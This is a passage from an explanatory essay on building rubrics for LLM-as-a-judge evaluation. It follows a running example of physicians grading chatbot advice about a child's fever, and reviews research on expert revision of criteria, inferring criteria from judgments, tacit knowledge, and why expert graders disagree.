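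| Safety of the diet | 1.2, then 2.0 | 0, then 0 | 1.2, then 0.2 |
| Asking follow-up questions | 2.6, then 0.6 | 0, then 0.4 | 0, then 0 |
| Being easy to understand | 0, then 4.2 | 0.6, then 1.8 | 1.2, then 0.4 |
| Visual formatting | 0, then 1.4 | 1.8, then 1.6 | 0.4, then 0.2 |

The dietitians drew their first criteria from professional knowledge, such as limits on added sugar and minimum amounts of fibre. None of these criteria dealt with clarity or formatting, but about a quarter of those in the second round did. The dietitians apparently assumed answers would be readable until they saw some that were not. They also responded to errors. When an answer recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling to someone who wanted to lose weight, the models did not flag the problem, but one dietitian added a criterion against both.

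Lay users cared about plain language, layout and cost from the start. They wrote no criteria on diet safety in either round, which is a good reason not to rely on them alone. The models mostly restated what the prompt asked for, and in nutrition none of their criteria required an answer to ask the person anything. That would be a serious gap in the fever case, where two of the five draft criteria give credit for asking the parent a question.

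Some of the models' additions contradicted the experts'. One model added a criterion that the answer should explain how refined grains relate to the glycaemic index, while a dietitian wanted the term left out. In a mathematics scenario, a teacher wanted the answer to stop after the first hint so the student could try the next step, but a model's criterion required the answer to set out the remaining steps. Both of the models' criteria sound sensible, and someone without the experts' experience might well have accepted them.

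The models date from 2024 and had minimal instructions, so current ones would probably write better criteria. The study also had only five participants of each kind in each field. More importantly, Szymanski and colleagues did not test whether any group's criteria, or the criteria from either round, led to more accurate grades. They recommend that experts write criteria before seeing any outputs and return later to look for errors and omissions, and that lay users contribute during ordinary usability testing. This arrangement fits what each group noticed, but nobody has yet compared it with others.

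### A team building a teaching chatbot

Szymanski also spent 12 weeks in the summer of 2025 with a team at a private American university that was building a chatbot to advise instructors on their teaching. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when the team tried something close to the loop under ordinary time pressure.

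The three developers first drafted criteria from online guides to good practice, but found the results too generic. They then ran three 90-minute workshops, each with two teaching experts. The experts edited the draft, looked at some of the chatbot's answers alongside the judge's scores, and finally used the chatbot themselves.

The judge's scores helped the experts understand what the criteria were for. Where they disagreed with a score, they clarified the wording of the criteria, adjusted the numerical scale or added context for the judge. But they could not rerun the judge during the workshop, so they never found out whether a change had worked, and they made only minor edits. One expert asked to be able to change a few words, see the new score, and check whether it now matched an expert's assessment of the answer. Without a way to rerun the judge, the physician in the fever example would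 not have known that her rewording had raised agreement from 13 answers to 18.

The task confused some of the experts. One had trouble remembering that the judge was evaluating the chatbot while the experts were evaluating the criteria. Some kept thinking about what they wanted from the chatbot. Another needed more time to connect the criteria with their own work, and would have liked to read them beforehand. Both problems seem fairly easy to fix by giving experts a worked example and sending them the criteria a few days early.

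Trust and ownership were also obstacles. One expert who had written sample consultations for the project worried about giving personal "tips and tricks" to a system that might take over part of the job. The experts were willing to help largely because colleagues at their own university ran the project, and they said they would have been less comfortable working for a company. Experts hired by a firm to write criteria may hold back some of what they know, which no interview technique would reveal.

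After the workshops, the team asked experts to grade whole conversations with the new criteria. Grading was so tedious that the developers took it over, confident that they had learned how the experts would judge. The study does not report how often they were right. The team also adjusted the judge's instructions until its rankings were closer to the manual ones, which by then came partly from the developers. The experts therefore had much less influence on the final scores than the workshops would suggest.

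The technical lead also suspected that a criterion might not matter if most outputs scored perfectly on it, and looked for criteria on which the models scored differently. That makes sense for choosing between two models but is a poor rule for safety. Almost every current model would probably pass "does not recommend aspirin for a two-year-old", but the physicians should keep that criterion in case a later model fails.

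### Sharper criteria or lower standards

When experts change a criterion after seeing outputs, they may have understood their own standard better, or they may have adjusted it to what the models produce. The grades alone don't show which happened. The people who relaxed "all proper nouns" to "most" may have realized that their rule was too strict, or they may have got used to a model that kept breaking it.

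Szymanski and colleagues compare the second possibility to overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training data and does badly on new data. In their study, experts, lay users and language models all began to write criteria about features of the answers they had read. After reading an answer that opened by calling a cereal a poor choice, a dietitian wanted answers to say right away whether a product was a good choice. Her criterion is sound, but she might not have asked for it if that answer had opened differently. Because outputs can influence criteria in this way, agreement between experts who have read the same outputs is weaker evidence than agreement between experts who have not.

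The criterion against the paleo diet and carb cycling catches an error that one model made, but the next model may recommend a different unsuitable diet. A broader criterion would cover more cases, although the judge would then have to decide which diets are unsuitable.

There is less evidence that revision improves criteria than that it changes them. Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen, in which a person chose the criteria, with a fully automatic system on 100 product descriptions that two of them had graded. The automatic system's nine checks caught 49% of the bad descriptions, while EvalGen's four caught 73%. Both sets wrongly failed 39% of the good ones. On a second task, using medical transcripts, EvalGen used three checks instead of five but caught no more bad outputs. Human involvement seems to have helped, but the test did not separate the benefit of seeing outputs from that of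 having a person choose the criteria. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which people agreed more when they shared a rubric that experts had refined, though people can also agree on a bad standard.

Medical examiners face a similar trade-off when they set pass marks with the Angoff method, in which a panel estimates how difficult each exam question is. *Implementing statistical equating for MRCP(UK) parts 1 and 2*, a paper on a British exam for physicians, cites research in which panels made nearly random estimates when they saw no results from real candidates. Panels that did see results may have relied on them so heavily that they stopped using their own judgment of the content. Estimating difficulty differs from judging quality, but these findings suggest that experts need to see some real performance and that deferring to it too much can replace their expertise.

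Experts can also shift toward the judge's opinion when they see it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this effect with 410 crowdworkers who labelled the themes in quotations from community discussions. When workers saw no suggestions, the labels chosen by a majority of them included 40% of those GPT-4 had picked. When they saw GPT-4's labels as suggestions, this rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the researchers presented them. The suggestions did not save time, but they made workers more confident.

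Schroeder and colleagues then used the workers' labels as the answer key for grading GPT-4. Its average F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.47 with the unaided labels and 0.79 with the assisted ones. The score was higher because the model's suggestions had changed the labels, not because the model had improved. The researchers note that crowdworkers may be easier to sway than physicians. But a physician who sees the judge's verdict before forming her own is in much the same position, and a rising agreement rate might only show that she has started to defer to the judge.

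### Safeguards

The simplest protection is a blind first pass, in which experts write their criteria before they see any outputs, then grade the outputs before they see the judge's verdicts. The project should keep the original criteria and first grades so that it can later count how often experts changed a grade to bring it closer to the judge's verdict, and how often they reworded a criterion to bring the judge's verdict closer to their grade.

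*Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) describes a prototype that enforces this order. The expert first highlights passages or writes notes on what matters. Only then can a language model put them into a standard form, and it may not propose criteria of its own. Before the expert commits to a wording, the program shows which outputs would match it, so the expert can see whether it is too narrow to match anything or too broad to separate good answers from mediocre ones. The teaching experts lacked this immediate feedback. The paper does not test whether the design produces better criteria.

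The sample should include outputs from several models, in random order and with the models' names hidden. If all the fever answers came from one chatbot, the physicians might start to think its habits are normal. It also helps to add a few answers that a person has written or deliberately made worse, for instance by deleting the question about the child's weight, because an omission that every model makes is easy to miss.

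The proportion of bad answers should stay roughly constant between rounds. In *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness*, people who saw fewer clear cases of illness began to count milder symptoms as illness, although the effect was small. Physicians might likewise become stricter as models improve, which would hide some of the improvement. They could also become more lenient. In *Hip fracture or not?*, experts were more willing to report a fracture when fractures were common, but novices were more willing when they were rare. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* found that the direction of the shift can also depend on whether people are told if each answer was right. Since the direction is hard to predict, controlling the proportion of bad answers is better than correcting for its effects afterwards.

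A held-out set tests whether the new wording works on answers that nobody used to write it. The kappa of 0.80 in the fever example is too high because the physician reworded the criterion to fix disagreements on those same 20 answers. If she grades 20 new answers, passes half and agrees with the judge on 16, kappa is 0.60. This is a fairer estimate, though still a rough one with so few answers. Some of the held-out answers should come from a model not in the first sample. If she uses any held-out answers to reword the criterion again, she needs a new set for the next test.

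The last safeguard is a record of every proposed change and the reason for it, including changes that the experts rejected. For the fever rubric, it might look like this:

| Criterion | Proposed change | What prompted it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the signs that mean the child needs a doctor now | Put them before any advice on care at home | Six answers buried the list | Accepted: parents may stop reading |
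| Does not recommend aspirin | Delete | Every answer passed | Rejected: a later model might fail |
| Ties the dose to the child's weight, or asks for the weight | Also accept a dose based on age | Most answers gave one | Rejected: the only argument was that models do it |

The reasons for a change show whether it reflects medical judgment or familiarity with the models. A good test is whether the physician could defend the change to a colleague who had never seen the outputs. The advice-line doctor might have a better argument for accepting a dose based on age, and the physicians would then have to settle that between themselves. Under the stricter rule in *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026), a language model may keep or strengthen existing criteria in light of experts' comments, and adds new ones only where the comments expose a gap. This prevents standards from slipping,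 but it leaves no way to remove a criterion that was wrong from the start.

The experts can reasonably stop revising the criteria when a new batch of outputs leads to no further changes. They should review the criteria again when the developer replaces the model, because the new one will make different mistakes. Some systems update their rubrics automatically during training for the same reason. With the record, the physicians can start from their earlier decisions and focus on answers that raise new issues.

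## Inferring criteria from judgments, and what words leave out

Interviews and revision both depend on experts putting their standards into words. An analyst can instead collect an expert's verdicts and work backwards to the standards that would produce them. The emergency physician might grade 200 fever answers from 0 to 10 without giving reasons. A judge checks the same answers against the five draft criteria, and a linear regression finds the weights that come closest to reproducing her grades. Rescaled to 30 points, the result might look like this:

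| Criterion | Weight the physicians assigned | Weight her grades imply |
|---|---|---|
| Ties the dose to the child's weight, or asks for the weight | 10 | 9 |
| Asks which medicine and strength the parent has | 7 | 2 |
| Lists the signs that mean the child needs a doctor now | 7 | 13 |
| Says how long to wait between doses | 4 | 5 |
| Suggests fluids and rest | 2 | 1 |

She agreed to 7 points for asking about the medicine, but whether a response asks hardly affects her grades. The regression does not show which column is right. She may have graded carelessly, or the physicians may have settled on 7 points without much thought. The implied weights are also unreliable when two criteria nearly always occur together, because the regression can split the weight between them almost arbitrarily.

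*Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) applies the same idea to many evaluators at once, such as reviewers who score a paper on several criteria and then give an overall recommendation. The learned formula shows how much a better score on each criterion raises the recommendation. Applying the same formula to every paper also removes differences that come only from how individual reviewers weight the criteria.

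### Why a model of an expert can beat the expert

Psychologists were already fitting such models to clinicians' judgments in the 1960s. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used ratings from 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones. Each psychologist rated 861 patients, using each patient's 11 scores on a personality test, the MMPI. Goldberg fitted a regression to each psychologist's ratings without using the true diagnoses. He then compared both the ratings and the regression's predictions with those diagnoses.

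| Correlation with the diagnosis | Psychologists | Their models |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Average | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Least accurate | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| All 29 ratings averaged | 0.35 | 0.33 |

The model was more accurate than the person it imitated for 25 of the 29 psychologists. When Goldberg fitted the models to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate than the psychologists in 72% of the comparisons.

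His explanation is that a clinician "has his days". A tired or distracted psychologist will rate the same patient differently on Tuesday than on Monday. The regression keeps the psychologist's general policy and discards this random variation. It also discards any real skill at reading combinations of scores, so the model wins only if the variation costs more than the skill is worth. Goldberg expressed the trade-off in two equations:

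expert's accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

model's accuracy = G × Rₑ

Rₑ measures how well a linear formula can predict the diagnoses, and Rₛ measures how well another can predict the expert's ratings. G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. C is the correlation between what the formulas leave unexplained, so it represents the expert's nonlinear skill. For the average psychologist, G was 0.68, Rₑ was 0.46, Rₛ was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The model's accuracy is therefore 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. The psychologist's accuracy is 0.31 × 0.77, or 0.24, plus less than 0.05 from nonlinear skill.

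That small gain from skill is surprising because clinicians believed this test had to be read as a pattern. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) summarizes later research with similar results, in which the nonlinear part of human judgment usually explains little. It adds that people become less consistent as the number of cues grows, which is a reason not to ask a physician for one overall grade based on 30 criteria.

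The exact weights may matter less than consistency. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, reported that even linear models with random weights beat real judges, once each cue was coded in the right direction. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, also by Dawes, reported that an equally weighted sum of applicants' test scores, grades and college selectivity correlated 0.48 with later faculty ratings, while the admissions committee's judgment correlated 0.19. Physicians could reasonably spend less time on whether a criterion deserves 5 points or 7, and more on whether they have the right criteria. But these results concern average accuracy over many cases, so they do not make it safe to give a dangerous overdose the same weight as a missing tip about fluids.

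Goldberg could show that the models were better than the psychologists because he had diagnoses to check them against. Nobody has a true grade for a fever answer, so when a model's grade differs from the physician's, the cause could be her error or something the model leaves out. The model also reproduces any mistake she makes consistently. Averaging several experts' judgments reduces the effect of individual quirks, and the average of all 29 psychologists beat both the typical psychologist and the typical model. But averaging requires every expert to judge every case.

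An accurate model of an expert's judgments does not necessarily reveal how the expert thinks. Goldberg describes an earlier experiment in which people learned a rule that depended on combinations of size, shape and colour. One person's answers correlated 0.84 with the truth, and a linear model of those answers reached 0.89, although the rule was not linear. Yuan (2026), in *Modelling Expert Cognition Beyond Behaviour*, argues that the same behaviour can come from different reasoning, but does not test this with an experiment. Two physicians might both fail an answer, one because it ignores the child's weight and the other because it is too long. Their identical verdicts would not predict how each would grade a short answer that also ignores the weight.

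### ARGO: searching for a rubric in words

Goldberg's test came with 11 numbers per patient. A chatbot's answer is prose, so somebody has to decide which features to measure. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, describe a system at OpenAI that automates this step. They call it ARGO, for Automated Rubric Grader Optimization. It starts from a reward model, which is trained on people's choices between pairs of answers and predicts which answer they would prefer, but gives no reasons. ARGO looks for a written rubric that leads a judge to the same preferences:

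1. A language model writes candidate rubrics, each with criteria and a scoring scheme.
2. A judge compares pairs of answers using each rubric, and ARGO measures how closely the judge's preferences match the reward model's. It compares probabilities as well as winners. If the reward model gives answer A a 90% chance of being preferred, a rubric that leads the judge to 85% does better than one that leads to 55%.
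3. Reinforcement learning makes the writer more likely to produce rubrics like the ones that matched best.
4. ARGO reviews the latest attempts, rewrites the writer's instructions to reflect what worked, and starts again.

Sodhi and colleagues applied this to reward models trained on two populations. Population A resembled ordinary ChatGPT users, and Population B consisted of experts who knew OpenAI's policies well. The rubric for A put relevance first and accuracy fourth, and favoured concrete content "even if minor inaccuracies". It also included a preference for answers that accept the user's premise and sound confident. The rubric for B favoured exact, brief and factually careful answers, and clarifying questions rather than guesses. The two groups saw different prompts and answers, so their preferences do not explain all of the difference.

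A rubric inferred from parents' choices might therefore reward a confident dose, even when the parent has named the wrong medicine. The inferred criteria describe what people chose, which is not always what they would defend. Another reward model in the study scored a good-looking web page with broken buttons higher than a plainer one. Written criteria make such preferences visible, so the physicians can strike out those they reject. Sodhi and colleagues have not tested whether training on an edited rubric removes the unwanted behaviour.

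On Population A, rubrics fitted to the reward model's preferences reached about 76% accuracy on new pairs, so they still disagreed with the reward model on roughly a quarter of them. Rubrics fitted to people's raw choices reached about 64%, and guessing would give 50%. Sodhi and colleagues suggest that the reward model smooths out noise in individual choices, much as Goldberg's regressions did. The early rubrics for Population B had complicated overrides, such as capping the total score of any answer with an invented citation. Later rubrics dropped most of these and matched the reward model better, because the judge often misapplied complicated rules.

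Experts can also provide more than a choice between two answers. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* tests each version of its rubric by using it to predict the experts' margin comments, then revises it where the predictions are wrong. *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (2026) keeps a proposed criterion only if at least a set share of the person's past examples satisfy it, which guards against criteria that sound plausible but that those examples don't support.

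These methods are improving quickly. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) learned criteria that came close to human-written ones on a test of rubrics, and concludes that the remaining gap comes largely from how developers obtain rubrics. If so, a better search would eventually find nearly all the criteria. But the preferences in its training data came from a language model, whose judgments may be easier to describe in criteria than a physician's.

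### Measuring what the criteria miss

In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much would remain after a thorough search. They collected 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgments, covering 42 tasks in seven domains: mathematics, software, law and policy, academia, journalism, creative writing and humour. The judgments were decisions people had already made, such as whether to merge a code change, accept a paper or upvote a story. Such records show what a field rewards in practice, but they also reflect luck, timing and fame.

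For each task, the researchers compared three models:

| Model | What it uses | Example from software |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable | Programs that check the text | Whether failing tests now pass |
| Articulated | The programs plus written criteria, applied by a judge | Whether the message explains what changed and why |
| Full | The text itself and the criteria scores, with training on people's decisions | Anything the model can learn from the text |

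They scored each model by AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen preferred text above a randomly chosen other one. Guessing gives 0.5, so only the excess over 0.5 counts as recovered preference. For upvotes on short stories, the three models scored 0.609, 0.665 and 0.792:

share recovered by stated criteria = (0.665 − 0.5) ÷ (0.792 − 0.5) = 57%

The programs alone recover 37% of what the full model can predict. The articulability gap is the 43% that the criteria do not predict. The calculation excludes noise and purely personal taste.

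The gap means little unless the search for criteria was thorough. Spangher and colleagues combined four automatic methods, one of which shows a language model examples with their outcomes and asks it for criteria that would explain those outcomes. They also drew on 53,413 criteria people had written in rubrics, professional guidance and community rules. After optimizing the judge's instructions for each criterion, they kept the most predictive criteria.

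To estimate the value of criteria that they had not found, they borrowed capture-recapture from ecology. If a biologist tags a netful of fish and the next netful is nearly all tagged, few fish remain uncaught. Here, a proposal that repeats an earlier criterion counts as a tagged fish:

value still missing ≤ gain from the last round × (share of new proposals ÷ share of repeats)

If the last round raised AUC by 0.006 and 40% of its proposals were new, the missing criteria would raise it by at most 0.006 × (0.4 ÷ 0.6), or 0.004. Spangher and colleagues tested this bound by cutting seven searches short at 30 points and comparing the bound with what the searches went on to find. It held in all seven.

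The bound assumes that searches tend to find valuable criteria before minor ones, so one rare but important criterion could invalidate it. In five tasks the bound also exceeded 0.05, so the gap could still shrink. More importantly, the bound applies only to what further searches of the same kind would add. No domain expert wrote criteria for the study, and an experienced editor or reviewer might suggest a criterion that automatic proposals would never include.

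### How large the gaps are

Of the 42 tasks, 28 had a full model and so a measurable gap. The summary ranges leave out some informative cases:

| Domain | Gap in the paper's summary | Tasks outside that range |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 8–26% | Competition solutions, 5% |
| Software | 8–28% | Programming contests, almost none |
| Peer review | 34–39% | Citations, 42% |
| Creative writing | 34–39% | Story upvotes, 43%; a best-of list, none |

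The figures for humour seem to conflict. The introduction says that people can articulate 61–85% of preference in humour, creative writing and peer review, which appears to put humour among the hardest domains. Later, the paper gives about 85% for joke upvotes and calls humour highly articulable. These statements are consistent if humour is at the top of the range and the other two domains are lower. Individual humour tasks range from about 68% to 96%, with a median of 85%. Programs recover only about 30%, so a judge can apply most of the criteria for a good joke but code cannot.

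One of the largest gaps between the articulated and full models came largely from pooling forums that weighted the same criteria differently. When the researchers predicted which posts moderators would remove from four forums for long-form writing, the articulated model scored 0.606 and the full model 0.889, a gap of 73%. After they fitted the same criteria to each forum separately, the articulated scores rose to between 0.696 and 0.837. A rubric fitted to six physicians' combined grades could likewise seem to miss a quality the physicians can't put into words, when the real difference is that the advice-line doctor and the family doctor want different answers.

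Gaps also tended to be larger where more people made the decision, with a correlation of 0.46 across the 28 tasks. Spangher and colleagues connect this with knowledge that belongs to groups, but they concede in an appendix that the number of judges is mostly a proxy for the type of decision. A few editors choose prize winners, while hundreds of readers vote on stories, and these decisions differ in many other ways. On the voting tasks, the number of judges is practically the outcome being predicted. The correlation is therefore poor evidence that adding a seventh physician would make a rubric less complete.

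### What happens when stated criteria do the choosing

A gap matters in practice if it changes which answer wins. Spangher and colleagues had both models pick the winner from groups of texts that people had already judged. The full model did better in 13 of 16 tasks. When the two models disagreed, the full model was right 4.4 times as often as the other about which paper would be highly cited, but only 1.4 times as often about which answer to a mathematics question was accepted.

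They then generated 18 responses per prompt and compared the models' rankings. On average, the full model's top-ranked response was at about the 70th percentile of the articulated model's ranking, while the articulated model's was at about the 60th percentile of the full model's. Choosing by stated criteria therefore sacrifices more of the unstated preferences than choosing by the full model sacrifices of the stated ones. For one prompt about a necromancer, the articulated model's top-ranked story had full marks for escalation and payoff and none for voice, while the full model's had the opposite scores.

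This hints at what training on a rubric might do, since models can over-optimise a reward. But the difference is modest, and the researchers neither asked people which generated stories they preferred nor trained a model on either signal. The full model also takes the criteria scores as input, so some asymmetry is expected.

### Tacit knowledge or an incomplete rubric

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". People recognise a familiar face among thousands, for example, without being able to say how. On this view, an expert's explicit rules always rest on skills that the rules do not contain, so a longer rubric captures more of what the expert knows but never all of it.

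The sociologist Harry Collins divided tacit knowledge into three kinds, which have different consequences for a rubric. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could state but haven't, perhaps because they keep it secret or don't realize that others lack it. Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body, such as how to balance on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge, such as how to ride in a particular city's traffic, belongs to a society, and people acquire it by taking part. Better interviews can recover the relational kind. The emergency physician's habit of asking about drinking was probably relational. Her sense of when a frightened parent will stop reading may be partly collective, since it depends on how people currently use chatbots.

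Ludwig Wittgenstein's work on rules suggests that no rule contains complete instructions for its own application. Spangher and colleagues cite a study in which food-safety inspectors applied the same written code to identical conditions and disagreed 60% of the time. Peer review among the inspectors reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not.

The gap could instead reflect missing criteria, weak judges, or biases unrelated to quality. Spangher and colleagues tested many versions of these explanations. Optimizing the instructions for each judge raised the articulated model's AUC by at most 0.05, and they estimate that an ideal judge would add at most 0.031. More flexible ways of combining the criteria did not help. These results make weak judges an unlikely explanation for the widest gaps.

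Popularity is harder to rule out. The time and order of posting predicted story upvotes better than the full model did, with an AUC of 0.829. Accounting for time and order cut one estimate of the gap from 0.097 to 0.037, although comparing only stories posted at similar points in a thread cut it by 30%. In a stricter test, the researchers removed everything in the full model's scores that nuisance features such as length and date could explain. The full model then stayed ahead of the criteria in only three of 13 tasks. The researchers consider the other ten results uninformative, because a longer story may really be better and the test removes that difference too. Their objection is fair, but those ten gaps are still less certain than the headline results suggest.

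Two further experiments suggest that the gap comes more from using lists of criteria than from the limits of language itself. In the first, a language model described each story in 60 words without knowing how many votes it had received. A model trained only on these descriptions closed 77% of the gap, so most of what the criteria missed could be put into words. In the second, the judge answered one overall question, whether a paper would be highly cited. Adding that answer to the criteria raised AUC to 0.868, close to the full model's 0.884. The researchers caution that a yes-or-no answer doesn't articulate anything and that the judge might have remembered famous papers. On stories, the overall question did worse than the criteria.

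Part of the remainder also seems to be knowledge of other work. Two annotators who read texts with large gaps often mentioned novelty, which a judge cannot assess from one text. When the researchers asked a judge whether jokes were cheap or overused, it flagged 99% of them. Giving the articulated model the outcomes of similar texts, with no new criteria, closed 46% of the gap for citations but none for jokes.

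Spangher and colleagues define the gap by what one trained model predicts and another does not. They do not claim to have shown that it is tacit knowledge "as a person holds it". The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that automatically assembled criteria miss a substantial part of what some communities reward, and that some of what they miss is exposure, pooled disagreement or context that the judge never saw. The rest may be tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense, but this method cannot isolate it.

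The gap averaged 13% for answers to a stated question and 30% for whole compositions such as stories and papers. This is probably the most relevant comparison for the fever rubric, but the researchers noticed the pattern only after seeing the results, and none of their domains was medicine, so 13% is a rough guide at best.

### What can carry the remainder

The easiest addition to a rubric is a set of worked examples. Next to the criterion on warning signs, the physicians could include one answer that makes them easy to find, one that buries them, and a sentence on why the second fails, so that a judge can compare a new answer with both. The experiment with similar texts suggests that past verdicts can help when quality depends on comparison, though the benefit varied greatly between tasks. The examples should differ in length and style, or the judge may learn to reward answers that merely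 resemble the good one.

A preference model trained on experts' choices can learn patterns that nobody has named, but it needs far more data. On two question-and-answer tasks, the full model added nothing detectable to the criteria when it trained on an eighth of the data, roughly 2,400 answers. When it trained on all the data, about 19,000 answers, it added 0.013 and 0.006 to AUC. Six physicians who each graded 50 answers a day would need about three months to grade that many. Goldberg's regressions usually beat the psychologists after only 86 patients. A small panel should therefore use its grades to check the weights of written criteria. A company such as OpenAI, which has far more feedback from physicians, can also consider training a preference model, and could use ARGO to look for biases in it.

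Human review can cover cases that neither method handles well. Spangher and colleagues recommend relying on rubrics where gaps are small and involving people where gaps are large. Reviewing every answer would defeat the purpose of a judge, so the physicians might read a random sample plus the answers on which the rubric and an overall verdict disagree most. The emergency physician would then see, for example, an 11,000-character reply that passes every criterion but gets a poor overall verdict. If she can say what is wrong with it, she can add a criterion; otherwise, the answer and her verdict can serve as a worked example.

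## Why experts disagree about the same output

A worked example helps a judge only if the six physicians would give it the same verdict, and often they would not. Suppose all six grade an answer about a child's fever for safety. The answer gives a dose range by age and tells the parent to get help if the child "seems unwell". Three physicians pass it and three fail it. A split like this can have at least five causes, and a remedy for one may not work for another.

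| Source | In the fever case | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | The parent does not mention whether the child is drinking, so the physicians assume different things | Add the fact to the test message, or state what a good answer does without it |
| Vague wording | "Seems unwell" brings a different child to mind for each physician | Replace the phrase with signs that anyone can check |
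| Different thresholds for risk | Two physicians agree that serious infection is unlikely, but only one would take the chance | Agree on a threshold and write it into the criterion |
| Different schools or values | A family doctor wants no dose before the weight, and the advice-line doctor wants a usable range at once | Record both positions and choose between them openly |
| Plain inconsistency | The same physician passes the answer on Monday and fails it on Friday | Average several physicians' verdicts |

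The sources of disagreement overlap. For example, a physician's risk threshold partly reflects their values, although physicians can compromise on it more easily because it is a number. Asking physicians for a one-sentence reason for every "fail" takes little effort and is enough to tell most of the sources apart. The exception is inconsistency, which shows up only when a physician grades the same answer twice.

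### Disagreement in fever care

Studies of feverish babies in hospital show most of these sources of disagreement. In *Physician's conceptions of the decision-making process when managing febrile infants*, Orfanos, Lindkvist and colleagues (2024) ran focus groups with 19 Swedish physicians about babies up to 60 days old. The hardest decision was whether to do a lumbar puncture, which tests for meningitis with a needle in the lower back. Some physicians doubted the temperatures parents measured at home, especially readings of 38.2 °C or lower when the baby had no fever on arrival. One wondered whether the thermometer was faulty or the baby's clothes were too warm.

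Two physicians can therefore read the same sentence from a parent and picture different babies, one with a fever and one without. Including a confirmed temperature in the test message would settle that. The child's weight should stay out of the message, because real parents often omit it and the test should show how a chatbot responds when they do. The criterion then has to define a good answer when the weight is missing, as "or asks for the weight" already does.

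Specialists can interpret the same vague wording differently. Venturini, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Management of well-appearing febrile infants aged 29–90 days*, asked 273 Italian paediatricians for their main criterion for judging whether a feverish baby is in good general condition. Of these, 42% chose a scoring system, 18% vigorous movement and crying, 17% skin colour and circulation, and 16% personal impression. Nobody chose the parents' report, which is all that a chatbot has. The paediatricians could pick only one criterion, and a baby who cries vigorously usually has good colour too, so they may agree about more babies than the survey suggests. But if a rubric only says that a child "appears well", each grader has to decide what that means.

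A rubric can also be unclear because it leaves a situation out. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three examiners grade the same 15 answers to three questions in the style of the Thai bar exam. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that handles several raters and graded scores. Alpha was 0.75 on two of the questions, which is good, but −0.34 on the other, which is worse than chance.

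The official grading rules did not cover an answer that reached the right conclusion without naming the decisive section of the law. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, and a third gave them 1 or 2. Adding a sentence to the rules would fix this, once somebody had decided which reading was right. The gap in the rules is real, but the value of −0.34 is very imprecise because the dispute involved only three answers.

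Physicians who agree on all the facts can still disagree about what to do because their thresholds for risk differ. One of the Swedish physicians thought it "better to perform LP on ten, than to miss one meningitis", while others saw no reason to put a healthy-looking baby through a lumbar puncture. Suppose the emergency physician and a family doctor both think 1 in 200 children who fit the parent's message has a serious infection. Sending all 200 to hospital means 199 unnecessary trips. The emergency physician will send them if she considers a missed infection 500 times as bad as an unnecessary trip, while the family doctor will keep them at home if he considers it 100 times as bad. A shared threshold would resolve their disagreement, but more medical evidence would not.

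Real hospitals differ by at least this much. *Variation in management of febrile infants younger than 90 days across London* (Habermann, Hartzenberg and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,008 visits. Depending on the hospital, physicians tested spinal fluid in 17.1% to 70.7% of visits and gave antibiotics by injection or drip in 35.4% to 90.2%. Only 2.2% of the babies had bacterial meningitis or bacteria in the blood. Differences in patients and available tests probably explain some of the range, but the guidelines also conflict. Britain's NICE guideline leads to antibiotics for 85–100% of such babies, while rules from Spain and North America allow up to about half to go home safely without them. Physicians following different respectable guidelines could easily give one another's answers a failing grade.

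Experts also disagree because they trained in different specialties. *Inter-specialty differences in the management of febrile neonates on prostaglandin E1* reports a survey about treating feverish newborns on a heart drug that can itself cause fever. Cardiac intensive care specialists chose a full set of infection tests plus antibiotics 65.6% of the time, compared with 38.7% for neonatologists. Years of experience made no significant difference. A panel drawn from one of these specialties would agree more than a mixed panel without being any more correct.

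### Three psychiatrists with different standards

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot replies about mental health on eight factors, using 1-to-5 scales. The psychiatrists first had a 90-minute session to practise using the scales in the same way. The reliability of a single psychiatrist's rating was still only 0.269, meaning that about 27% of the variation in ratings came from differences between the replies and the rest from the psychiatrists.

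The psychiatrists agreed least on "boundaries", meaning how clearly a reply conveyed a chatbot's limits. One psychiatrist rated 170 replies a 4, and another rated 163 of the same replies a 2. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

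Jafari and colleagues conclude that better measurement cannot resolve disagreements like this. That conclusion seems too strong for this example. Both psychiatrists could easily agree on whether a reply contains the reminder, so separate criteria for the reminder and the referral would probably bring their verdicts close together. They would still disagree about how many points the reminder deserves, but that dispute would be visible in the weights, where somebody could settle it, rather than hidden in 360 ratings.

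Low agreement is not inevitable on this subject. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians rated how chatbots handled suicide risk, and the reliability of their ratings was about 0.77. The scales and replies differed, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Reliability, like kappa, falls when nearly all the replies are about equally good.

### Kinds of noise

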